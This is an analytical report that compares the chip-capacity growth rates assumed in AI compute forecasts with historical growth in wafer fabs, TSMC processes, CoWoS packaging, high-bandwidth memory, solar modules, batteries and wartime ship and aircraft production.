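# Chip capacity growth assumed in AI compute forecasts, compared with the historical record

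## What do forecasters mean by growth in AI chip capacity?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that modern AI requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of AI hardware. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so any forecast of AI progress depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how fast the supply can grow.

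Published growth figures can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to a scenario called AI 2027, forecasts that the world's computing power for AI will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027 (each year's amount is 2.25 times the last). It also forecasts that the area of AI chips will grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, the capacity of the relevant factories by about 1.15, and the computing power of the leading AI company by 3.4. These four figures apply to different stages of the process that turns silicon wafers into running data centres.

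### From wafer to data centre

Most companies that sell AI chips outsource the manufacturing. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). China's Huawei relies on a separate supply chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. TSMC's factories, or fabs, build circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across. AI chips need leading-edge wafers, which are made with the most advanced processes in volume production, here mainly TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for such wafers, plus or minus five percentage points. Fabs need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

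A finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. The yield, or fraction of dies that work, is typically 50% to 85% on advanced processes. It falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

Memory comes from other companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship the stacks to TSMC, which mounts them beside the processor dies. This step is advanced packaging, and TSMC's version of it, CoWoS, handles virtually all high-end AI chips. When packaging fails, the attached die and memory go to waste as well. For a chip with a single die, the number of leading-edge wafers behind a batch therefore works out as

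wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

In a hypothetical example with 60 dies per wafer, a 70% die yield and a 95% packaging yield, making a million chips takes about 25,000 wafers. Raising the die yield to 80% would produce about 140,000 more chips from the same number of wafers, without expanding any fab.

Memory output can grow without any increase in the number of AI chips, because newer chips can each use more memory. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, carries 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the B300 of 2025 carries 288 GB. If every buyer switched from the H100 to the B300, memory makers would need to produce 3.6 times as many gigabytes to equip the same number of chips.

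A chip takes months to get from a finished wafer to a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that the chip takes up packaging capacity about eight weeks before the sale. After the sale, the chips go into servers and the servers into a data centre. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that this installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks.

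### The units

Wafer capacity is the number of wafers that fabs or packaging lines can process in a month or a year. Analysts often quote capacity as of the end of December, but "growth in CoWoS capacity in 2025" can mean either growth from one December to the next or growth in the total for the year. The estimates of CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI collects range from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, from 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and from 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Taking midpoints, monthly capacity grew by a factor of 1.9 during 2025. If the lines expanded steadily, TSMC could package 2.1 times as many wafers over the whole of 2025 as over the whole of 2024.

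The number of finished chips is a worse measure of capacity, because people count chips differently and chips vary widely in computing power. Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a total of 6 million Blackwell GPUs (Blackwell is the generation that includes the B300). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) points out that Huang counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so customers had received 3 million chips in the ordinary sense. In Epoch AI's sales table, one B300 has the computing power of nearly thirteen of Google's small TPU v5e chips. Dean accounts for differences in chip size by adding up silicon area, with an H100-sized chip as the unit, so a processor with twice the silicon counts twice.

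Area doesn't measure how much computation each square millimetre can do, so forecasters convert chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Dean instead uses total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The two measures agree in most cases, because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

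H100e is a paper specification that leaves out how fast a chip can access its memory and how well chips communicate with one another. These omissions matter more for running a model than for training one. In a one-year comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6× and the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6×. A forecaster who relies on H100e alone may badly underestimate how many AI workers the world could run.

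A total in H100e may refer to the chips that designers sold in a given year, which is a flow, or to all chips sold so far and not yet retired, which is a stock. The stock can include every chip sold or only those already operating. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million of these were operating, assuming one quarter between sale and use, or 12 million assuming two. Because sales are growing quickly, a delay of even one quarter lowers the total by a fifth.

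The last unit is gigawatts of data-centre power, which is popular because companies announce it. A gigawatt figure may cover only the chips or the whole site, which draws roughly twice as much because it includes cooling, networking and servers. Computing power also grows faster than electricity use, because chips get more efficient. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, a factor of about 3.2. Epoch AI converts the same expansion to a rise from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e, a factor of more than 4.

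### How growth rates multiply

A growth factor is one year's amount divided by the previous year's, so 1.65× means growth of 65% and 2.25× means growth of 125%. Some authors use doubling times instead. A growth factor g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which is nearly 17 months for 1.65×, a little over 10 for 2.25×, 9 for 2.5× and 7 for 3.3×. Over three years, growth of 1.65× a year multiplies the starting amount by 4.5, and 2.25× a year multiplies it by more than 11.

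The computing power that comes off the production lines in a year is the area of the chips times the average performance per unit of area, so the growth factors multiply too:

growth in computing power produced = growth in chip area × growth in performance per area

Suppose the industry makes a million H100-sized chips, each as good as an H100. The next year it makes enough silicon for 1.65 million chips of that size, and the same area of silicon performs 1.35 times as well. Output has grown from 1 million to about 2.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The factors 1.65 and 1.35 are Dean's, and Dean rounds their product up to 2.25.

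The same calculation can be done with the number of chips and the performance per chip. According to Epoch AI, the number of Google TPUs shipped rose by about two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU became about 1.2 times as powerful. But multiplying growth in area by growth in performance per chip counts the extra silicon twice. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, partly because chips have become bigger. For example, Dean projects that Nvidia's Rubin GPU will have six times the performance of an H100 with 2.4 times the silicon, which is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area.

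The growth of a single developer's computing power also depends on how fast its share of the world's total grows. If the leading company's share rises by a factor of 1.5 a year, its computing power grows by 1.65 × 1.35 × 1.5, or about 3.3. (Dean gets 3.4 by starting from the rounded 2.25.) Something like this happened in 2025, when OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold and Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock tripled, without any factory having to quadruple its output. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, this source of growth has a limit that the other two lack. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips, whose share grew 1.5× a year, would own or rent all of them in less than six years.

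### Stock and flow

Multiplying growth in area by growth in performance gives the growth of the flow (the output of new chips), but Dean uses it as the growth of the stock (all the chips in use). This causes little error if output has been growing at a steady rate for some years, because the stock then grows at about the same rate. The shortcut fails when the growth rate of output changes. In the invented example below, the world starts with 1 million H100e and nobody retires any chips.

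| Year | Produced in the year (million H100e) | Growth of flow | In use at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2.0× |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0× | 6 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0× | 14 | 2.3× |
| 4 | 8 | 1.0× | 22 | 1.6× |

The flow grows faster than the stock in year 2 and more slowly in year 3. In year 4 production does not grow, yet developers end the year with 1.6 times the computing power they started with. The stock's growth factor is 1 plus this year's output divided by last year's stock, so the stock can grow even when output does not. The real figures for 2025 resemble those for year 3. The stock tripled, while Epoch AI estimates that new installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024.

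Even careful sources blur the difference between total capacity and the capacity added each quarter. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to the H100e sold in each quarter. In October 2026 it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The two figures differ mostly because the longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew at roughly 6× a year, so the gap between them is not evidence of a sharp slowdown during 2026. Epoch AI's 3.3× is also unrelated to the 3.3× worked out above for a leading company.

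### What 2.25× a year requires of a fab

Dean can combine a growth factor of 2.25 for computing power with one of about 1.15 for fab capacity because very little of the growth in computing power has to come from new fabs. A factor of 1.35 comes from better performance on the same area of silicon. The remaining factor of about 1.65 does require more silicon for AI chips, but chip designers can get that without new fabs if they outbid other customers for existing wafers. The four largest US designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

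AI already takes almost all packaging-line and HBM capacity, so it can gain little more by outbidding other buyers. Dean assumes that the raw capacity of each doubles every year, but that part of the gain is lost because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to build. Comparing 2.25× with the fastest fab expansion on record therefore tests a claim that Dean didn't make. The figure to test is 1.15× for fabs and 2× for packaging and memory.

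## How fast has chipmaking capacity ever grown?

Capacity growth of 1.15× in a year would be close to the best on record for the chip industry as a whole, but unremarkable for the most advanced processes. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew about 2.6× in 2024. A precedent is therefore useful only if it measures the same thing as the forecast and starts from a roughly similar size.

### World wafer capacity

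In a normal year the world's wafer capacity grows by 4% to 9%. The market research firm IC Insights tracked it for many years, and IC Insights' *New IC Manufacturing Lines to Boost Total Industry Wafer Capacity 8%* (2018) gives an average of 4.8% a year from 2012 to 2017. Later figures from the same firm, in Evertiq's *Wafer capacity to climb 8.7% as 10 new fabs enter production* (2022), run from 178.9 million wafers a year in 2016 to a forecast of 263.6 million in 2022. That is 6.7% a year, with no single year above 8.7%. (Industry totals normally convert every wafer to the area of a 200 mm, or 8-inch, wafer. A 300 mm wafer, the size used for AI chips, counts as 2.25.)

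The AI boom hardly shows in these totals. SEMI (2024), the trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, put capacity growth in 2023 at 5.5%. In a June update, it forecast growth of 6% in 2024 and 7% in 2025, which would bring world capacity to 33.7 million wafers a month.

The long-run average is about the same. According to IC Insights' *Record Amount of IC Capacity Forecast to be Added in 2021* (2019), the number of chips produced grew by 6.5% a year from 2000 to 2019, and 86% of that growth came from starting more wafers. Wafer starts therefore grew by roughly 5.6% a year. They measure actual use rather than capacity, but over nineteen years the difference has little effect on the average.

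The fastest growth in any of these series was in 2007, when capacity rose about 17% according to SEMI (Semiconductor Digest, 2008). Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS), a programme that collected figures from chipmakers, recorded a 16.3% rise in integrated-circuit capacity in the year to the third quarter of 2007 (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). An earlier SEMI estimate, in Fierce Electronics' *300 mm, Memory Main Growth Drivers for Fab Spending*, put the added capacity at about 23 million wafers a year, or 16%, which implies a starting capacity of about 144 million.

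The quarterly SICAS figures also show growth over longer periods. Capacity rose from 1.45 million wafers a week in the third quarter of 2004 to 2.10 million three years later, or 13% a year. Measured from the first quarter of 2003, it grew about 12% a year for four and a half years. For MOS chips, the type that includes nearly all processors and memory, the three-year rate is just under 15%. On the most favourable of these measures, then, the industry has once sustained growth of about 1.15× a year for three years. SEMI's figures are similar, with growth near or above 10% in every year from 2003 through 2007, according to CIOL.

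The run ended with a 6% fall in world capacity in 2009, the largest drop IC Insights had recorded. Capacity had fallen only once before, in 2002, after the boom of 2000. Chipmakers cut their investment by 29% in 2008 and 40% in 2009 and took many old lines out of service. In May 2008 SEMI had still expected growth in the high single or low double digits for the next two years. By August it expected 9% for 2008, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *2009 outlook improved with new fab announcements* (2008), and the edition of the forecast that CIOL covered gave only 5%.

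The 2007 record for percentage growth has stood for so long partly because the industry is now much bigger. IC Insights' record for wafers added in one year, also set in 2007, was somewhat above 18 million. The firm expected a new record of 21 million in 2022, but this was growth of only 8.7% because the base was larger. The industry was smaller in the 1980s and 1990s, so a year in those decades may well have beaten 17%. The quarterly SICAS figures above go back only to 2003, so 17% is the highest documented growth rate but may not be the highest ever.

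### TSMC

TSMC has roughly a tenth of the world's wafer capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. TSMC's own reports put its capacity at 8.18 million wafers in 2014 and 16 to 17 million in 2023, counted as 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents, which is growth of 7.7% to 8.5% a year. TSMC reports that growth then slowed to 6% in 2024 and 3% in 2025, and it plans no increase in 2026.

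TSMC's capacity grew faster during the smartphone boom. Its total capacity rose 14% in 2010, according to its 2010 Q4 earnings call, then 17% in 2011, when it reached 13.2 million 8-inch equivalent wafers. TSMC expected another 12% in 2014. Converting the capacity figures to the same wafer size and working backwards gives growth of about 13% a year from 2009 to 2014.

The fastest year by far was 2000. TSMC (2000) expected its capacity to reach 3.4 million 8-inch wafers that year, 90% more than in 1999. But 700,000 of those wafers came from TASMC and WSMC, two chipmakers it had just taken over, and mergers don't add to the world's capacity. Without the mergers, TSMC's capacity would have grown by about 50%, still far more than in any year since.

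Other foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) were expanding at the same time. Lineback (2000), in *Foundry expansions not expected to cause capacity glut*, added up the plans of the three largest, including TSMC. They planned to increase capacity by 57% in 2000, from 4.30 million wafers to 6.77 million, and by another 34% in 2001. The three had less than a tenth of world output, so even if every fab had opened on schedule, the extra wafers in 2000 would have equaled 5% to 6% of the wafers processed worldwide in 1999.

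There is no neat annual series for TSMC's capacity in the early 2000s, but figures from before and after set a minimum for its fastest growth over three and five years. Capacity rose from about 1.8 million 8-inch wafers in 1999 to about 9.9 million in 2009, or 19% a year, so growth must have averaged at least 19% a year in one of the two five-year halves. Capacity jumped so much in 2000 that even if TSMC had added nothing in 2001 and 2002, growth from 1999 to 2002 would have averaged 24% a year. Both rates include the mergers. They are also close to the planned growth path of 25% a year described by Morris Chang, TSMC's chairman at the time.

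Wafer shipments can grow much faster than capacity when a company has idle lines. TSMC shipped 15.0 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, up 16% from 12.9 million in 2024, while its capacity grew only 3%. It had room to do this because its 2024 shipments used only three-quarters of its capacity of about 17 million. TSMC had no such slack in 2014, when, according to its *Business Scope*, it shipped 8.26 million wafers, slightly more than its nominal capacity of 8.18 million. A company can fill an idle line only once, so a year like 2025 is weak evidence for how fast output can grow over five years.

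### Why one process can double while the total barely moves

Production on a single manufacturing process can grow much faster than a chipmaker's total output. TSMC's *2013 Business Overview* reports that shipments of wafers made with its 28 nm process, then its newest in volume production, rose nearly threefold in 2013. TSMC's total wafer shipments rose 12% that year, from 14.04 million to 15.67 million 8-inch equivalents.

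The gap exists partly because a new process starts as a small share of output. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 0.71 million 3 nm wafers in 2024 and 1.28 million in 2025, an increase of about 80%. Those wafers made up only 5.5% of TSMC's shipments in 2024, so their growth alone would raise the total by about 4.4%.

The other reason is that chipmakers often make room for a new process by converting lines that ran an old one, and they may lose capacity while they do so. TSMC's total capacity dipped slightly at the end of 2011, partly because it was converting lines in its 12-inch fabs. The flat total planned for 2026 probably reflects conversion on a larger scale, since TSMC also expects a fast ramp of its 2 nm process, which entered volume production only in the last quarter of 2025.

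In 2007, a record year, industry-wide capacity for MOS chips with features smaller than 120 nm, then the leading edge, grew by 49%, from about 628,000 to 935,000 wafers a week, according to SICAS. Total MOS capacity grew by 17.5%. All of the net growth was at the leading edge, which gained 307,000 wafers a week while the total gained 302,000. Capacity for chips with larger features shrank slightly.

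Capacity for a single wafer size can also grow faster than total capacity. TSMC's capacity for 12-inch wafers rose 37% in 2010, from 1.84 million to 2.52 million, while the company's total capacity rose 14% (Taipei Times, 2010). SEMI expected worldwide 12-inch capacity to double between the start of 2007 and the end of 2008 (Semiconductor Digest, 2007). In both cases chipmakers were moving to larger wafers, and total capacity grew far more slowly.

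The growth factor of a new process also depends heavily on how recently it began. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3 nm output rose from about 150,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2023 to 300,000 a year later and 400,000 a year after that, so it doubled and then grew by a third. The 2026 factor for 2 nm will be very large because TSMC made so few of those wafers in 2025, and it will be almost useless for forecasting growth in 2027.

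For AI chips, it is more useful to count the 5 nm and 3 nm families together, because designers can use either. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 2.2 million of these wafers in 2024 and 3.4 million in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.5. This somewhat overstates the trend, because shipments were weak in early 2024, falling from about 540,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2023 to about 420,000 in the first quarter of 2024. From the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, shipments grew by a factor of 1.34 a year.

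Epoch AI calculates these counts by dividing revenue by a fixed price per wafer, so any price rise looks like extra wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis gets 3 nm totals between 4% and 12% lower for each quarter of 2025, though its figures also rise steeply over the year. Still, growth of a third a year in wafers is much faster than SEMI's forecasts for advanced capacity. SEMI expected capacity at 5 nm and below to grow by 13% in 2024, and SEMI (2025) forecast growth of 69% in advanced capacity through 2028, or about 14% a year if the count starts at the end of 2024. Price rises and idle lines coming back into use may each explain part of the difference. Dean's 1.15 for fabs is in line with SEMI's forecasts and well below the apparent growth in TSMC's shipments.

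### Memory, in wafers and in bits

The major national expansions were probably in memory chips, first in Japan and then in South Korea, but they are hard to measure in wafers. Japanese companies came to dominate memory in the 1980s, long before the SICAS and SEMI figures used here begin, and their success is usually measured by market share, which does not convert into wafers.

The evidence for South Korea is indirect. Samsung had the most capacity in the world in SEMI's figures for 2007, followed by Hynix (now SK Hynix), and memory fabs were among the fastest-growing kinds. Memory makers therefore accounted for a large part of that year's growth, the fastest on record. The growth rate of 16% or 17% is for the whole world, though, and the Korean companies' own growth may have been considerably higher.

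The clearest case in wafers is more recent and comes from China. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* expected the country's wafer capacity for memory to rise by 95% from 2019 through the end of 2021, which is 1.25× a year counting from the start of 2019, or 1.4× counting from the end. China's capacity for all integrated circuits grew by 14% in 2019 and 21% in 2020, and SEMI expected at least 17% in 2021. Those three years, a period of heavy investment, average about 17%, roughly the same as the world's growth in its best single year.

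Histories of memory often contain much higher growth rates because they count bits. The bits produced in a year are the number of wafers times the bits on each wafer, and the second factor has grown far faster than the first. For decades, makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, brought out a new generation about every three years with four times as many bits per chip. A factor of 4 in three years is nearly 1.6× a year. If a company also ran 12% more wafers each year, and got the same number of chips from each wafer, its output in bits would grow by almost 1.8× a year. (In practice the chips got bigger too, which took back some of the gain.)

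By contrast, IC Insights found that the number of good chips per wafer rose by only 0.9% a year across the industry between 2000 and 2019. Designers mostly used smaller circuits to fit more circuitry on each chip rather than to get more chips from a wafer.

A growth rate in bits includes progress in chip design and miniaturisation, so comparing it with a growth rate in wafers counts that progress as new factory space. In the example above, the company's fabs expanded by 12% a year, so the 1.8× growth in bits would not be a precedent for doubling the number of wafers. Bits are a fairer comparison for computing power, which also depends on both the amount of silicon and what each square millimetre can do.

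### Packaging and high-bandwidth memory

CoWoS is the only part of the chip supply chain where capacity measured in wafers has more than doubled in a year from a known starting point. At the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI uses, capacity grew from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, which is growth of 2.6 times and then 1.9 times. The full ranges allow growth of 2.2 to 3.1 times in the first year and 1.6 to 2.1 times in the second.

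TSMC's packaging capacity grew faster than the company had planned. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that TSMC had announced it would expand this capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Starting from the December 2023 level, that would give a little under 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. TSMC seems to have passed that level a year early. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. That would mean growth of about 1.4× during 2026 and an average of 1.9× a year over the three years.

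CoWoS capacity was much easier to double when it was small. It started at 14,500 wafers a month, or 174,000 a year, about 1% of the number of wafers TSMC's fabs could process in 2023. One new plant can greatly increase a total that small. TSMC opened a packaging plant, Advanced Backend Fab 6, in 2023. At full capacity it could handle up to 83,000 wafers a month, according to Epoch AI, several times what all the CoWoS lines could handle at the time. By the end of 2025, CoWoS capacity had grown nearly fivefold, and doubling it again meant adding 70,000 wafers a month instead of 14,500.

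Dean's assumption that packaging capacity doubles every year therefore has a precedent, but a short one. The evidence is also thin, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and Epoch AI takes its figures for 2023 to 2025 from the industry publications SemiWiki and TrendForce. For growth before 2024, the only evidence is Epoch AI's remark that recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100% a year, so nobody can calculate a five-year growth rate with any confidence.

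Capacity growth is even harder to measure for high-bandwidth memory, because there is no public data series on how many wafers go into it. The best annual figures are for sales in dollars. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a 1.9× increase that partly reflects price changes and a shift to more expensive generations of memory. The yearly totals also hide a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 1.5 times those of a year earlier, and that they fell in one quarter in between.

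In 2024, Epoch AI cited expectations that output of high-bandwidth memory would grow to two to three times its 2023 level. Much of this growth came from converting lines that had made ordinary DRAM, so the world's total memory capacity grew by much less. New TSMC processes follow the same pattern. Such growth can continue only while there are DRAM lines to convert and their owners are willing to make less of everything else. One analyst firm expected volume to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. If output did double or triple in the first year, that forecast implies growth of only 20% to 35% a year over the other four.

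Epoch AI finds a much higher growth rate, 4.0× to 4.5× a year, for the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips. Bandwidth is the speed at which chips can read their memory. The total rises both when designers ship more chips and when each chip has faster memory, so its growth, like growth in bits, is not a precedent for growth in memory factories.

### The fastest documented growth

The table gives the best rates in the sources above. Growth factors are per year, and a dash means there is no usable figure. Wafers are counted as 8-inch equivalents for the world and TSMC's total, and as 12-inch wafers for individual processes and CoWoS.

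| Quantity | Best year | Best three years | Best five years | Size at the start of the best year | Source and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World wafer capacity (long-run average about 1.05–1.07×) | 1.17× (2007) | 1.13× (2004–2007) | 1.12× (4½ years to 2007) | about 144 million wafers a year | SEMI, in Semiconductor Digest, and SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest; good from 2003, thin before |
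| World leading-edge capacity (MOS below 120 nm) | 1.49× (to Q3 2007) | – | – | 628,000 wafers a week | SICAS, in Semiconductor Digest; one year only |
| TSMC, all capacity, 1999–2009 | 1.9× (2000), or about 1.5× without mergers | at least 1.24× (1999–2002), if capacity did not shrink after 2000 | at least 1.19× | about 1.8 million wafers a year | TSMC; longer runs are minimums and include mergers |
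| TSMC, all capacity, since 2009 (1.08× in 2014–2023) | 1.17× (2011) | 1.13× (2010–2013) | 1.13× (2009–2014) | about 11.3 million wafers a year | TSMC; good, with some years worked out from growth rates |
| One new process at TSMC | nearly 3× (28 nm, 2013) | – | – | – | TSMC; shipments, not capacity |
| TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families together | 1.5× (2025) | 1.34× (two years, Q4 2023 to Q4 2025) | – | 2.2 million wafers a year | Epoch AI; shipments estimated from revenue |
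| Memory wafers, China | – | 1.25× to 1.4× (2019–2021, two or three years) | – | – | SEMI; partly a forecast |
| Memory wafers, Japan and South Korea | – | – | – | – | no separate wafer counts |
| CoWoS packaging | 2.6× (2024) | 1.9× (2023–2026, the last year an estimate) | – | 14,500 wafers a month | Epoch AI; thin, from industry reports |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2× to 3× by volume (2024, expected); 1.9× in dollars (2025) | – | – | $18 billion a year (for 2025) | Epoch AI for volume, Epoch AI for dollars; thin, no wafer counts |

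## Have other industries ever grown faster?

Other industries have grown much faster than chipmaking, at least for a few years. US shipyards delivered seven times as much merchant tonnage in 1942 as in 1941, though most of the increase came from yards working faster, not from new yards. In two five-year periods, makers of solar modules expanded their factory capacity by an average of about 1.5× a year. The fastest documented growth in the world's wafer capacity over a similar length of time is 1.12× a year.

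### The comparison with phones, solar panels and genomes

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about 4× a year, and compared this with three earlier booms. Mobile phone adoption grew 2× a year from 1980 to 1987, solar installations 1.5× a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing 3.3× a year from 2008 to 2015. AI training was growing faster than any of them. (For frontier language models, Epoch AI now puts the rate at roughly 5× a year since 2020.)

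The comparison gives context for growth of 4× a year, but it doesn't test whether factories could keep up, because the 4× is growth in the amount of calculation in a single training run. A developer can enlarge a run by buying more of the chips already on the market, switching to better chips or running them for longer. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and training runs have also become about 20% longer each year.

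Training runs were also small compared with the supply of chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Those chips needed about 27 megawatts, less than 1% of North America's 3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2023. Meta could have used four times as many chips without any fab having to expand.

The other three figures don't measure factory growth either. Phone adoption measures how many people use phones, and laboratories can sequence more genomes because each machine gets faster. The solar figure appears to be growth in the stock of panels. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025) gives a world total of 0.79 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2001 and 40.6 GW at the end of 2010, so the total grew 1.55× a year.

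Solar power could be a very different precedent from the same period. Annual installations grew by an average of 1.6× per year, and by 2.8× in 2008, although factories increased their output of modules by only 1.8× that year. Nearly half of the 2008 installations were in Spain, where annual installations then fell from 3,279 megawatts to 49.

### What makes a precedent match

A past case is a matched precedent for a forecast if it measures the same quantity, lasts about as long, and starts from a comparable size. A forecast of fab capacity therefore needs a precedent in factory capacity, not in users or installed equipment. The duration matters because growth over one year is weak evidence for a five-year forecast.

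Size is the hardest to compare across industries, because bombers and wafers have no common unit. A rough test is whether the industry was still new or already employed a large share of the workers, suppliers and machinery it would need to grow. Mobile phones fail this test as a precedent for fabs. Doubling every year for seven years is a 128-fold increase, but mobile phones started from a very small base, since hardly anyone had one in 1980.

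### Solar modules and batteries

Solar modules are the best match for fabs outside the chip industry, because Masson and colleagues report factory capacity as well as output. The table shows the two fastest periods since 2007. (The same series has capacity growing 2.7× in 2007 itself, but its coverage of countries changed at about that time, so some of the jump may come from better counting.)

| Year | Modules produced (GW) | Growth | Factory capacity (GW a year) | Growth |
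|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.0 | – | 7.7 | – |
| 2008 | 7.1 | 1.77× | 12.7 | 1.65× |
| 2009 | 11.3 | 1.60× | 20.3 | 1.60× |
| 2010 | 21.4 | 1.90× | 34.8 | 1.71× |
| 2011 | 36.6 | 1.71× | 52.0 | 1.49× |
| 2012 | 36.5 | 1.00× | 58.0 | 1.12× |
| … | | | | |
| 2019 | 140 | 1.21× | 219 | 1.19× |
| 2020 | 179 | 1.28× | 327 | 1.49× |
| 2021 | 242 | 1.35× | 483 | 1.48× |
| 2022 | 379 | 1.56× | 717 | 1.48× |
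| 2023 | 612 | 1.62× | 1,103 | 1.54× |
| 2024 | 726 | 1.19× | 1,405 | 1.27× |

Solar capacity grew by an average of 1.50× a year from 2007 to 2012 and 1.45× a year from 2019 to 2024. The second period is the more useful precedent because solar was already a large industry by then.

Two things make it less impressive as a precedent for fabs. The first is that gigawatts include progress in the product, much as bits do in memory. In 2015 a solar cell needed 5.6 grams of purified silicon per watt, and by 2024 it needed about 2 grams. Output in watts grew 1.31× a year over those nine years, but the weight of silicon that went into it grew only about 1.17× a year. (Wafers also became thinner, so their area grew faster than their weight.)

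The second is that manufacturers built more factories than they could use. They ran them at 64% of capacity in 2019 and 52% in 2024. Module prices in China fell more than 60% from their early-2023 level, and manufacturers' losses since early 2024 approached $5 billion, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). Growth in installations slowed from 93% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Module shipments did not grow in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* includes a forecast that installations will fall by about 53 GW in 2026.

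The lithium-ion battery industry has grown at a similar rate. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* reports that vehicle manufacturers used 1.2 terawatt-hours of these batteries in 2025, more than seven times as much as in 2020. That is nearly 1.5× a year, though growth in 2025 was just under 30%, so it must have been faster in earlier years. For lithium-ion batteries of all kinds, Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025* reports a sixfold increase over the same five years, or 1.43× a year.

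Battery factories had a nominal capacity of more than 4 TWh at the end of 2025, about 30% more than a year earlier. Demand that year was only 1.59 TWh, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global lithium ion battery demand rose 29% in 2025*. Some of the gap is capacity that manufacturers can't use yet. The IEA finds that most plants can take more than five years after opening to get close to their nominal output. Nominal capacity can therefore grow years before battery production does.

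Battery storage for electricity grids appears to have grown even faster. Installed capacity in 2025 was eleven times that of 2021, or growth of 1.8× a year, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). But this figure measures the total stock of installed batteries, which started small and can grow without new factories. In the United States, LG Energy Solution, Ford and others switched more than 50 gigawatt-hours of battery manufacturing capacity to a cheaper type of cell in 2025, mainly to supply the storage market.

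### Ships and aircraft in the Second World War

The highest growth rates come from the American war effort. The shipping figures below are from the United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). They are deliveries to the Commission, which ran the merchant shipbuilding programme, measured in deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry). The aircraft figures are from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of US Army Air Forces statistics.

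| Year | Ships delivered (million deadweight tons) | Growth | Military aircraft built | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 0.64 | 1.9× | 6,028 | – |
| 1941 | 1.16 | 1.8× | 19,445 | 3.2× |
| 1942 | 8.09 | 7.0× | 47,675 | 2.5× |
| 1943 | 19.27 | 2.4× | 85,433 | 1.8× |
| 1944 | 16.3 | 0.8× | 95,272 | 1.1× |

Ship deliveries grew an average of 3.1× a year from 1940 to 1943, and 2.2× a year over the full five years. Aircraft output on average doubled every year from 1940 to 1944.

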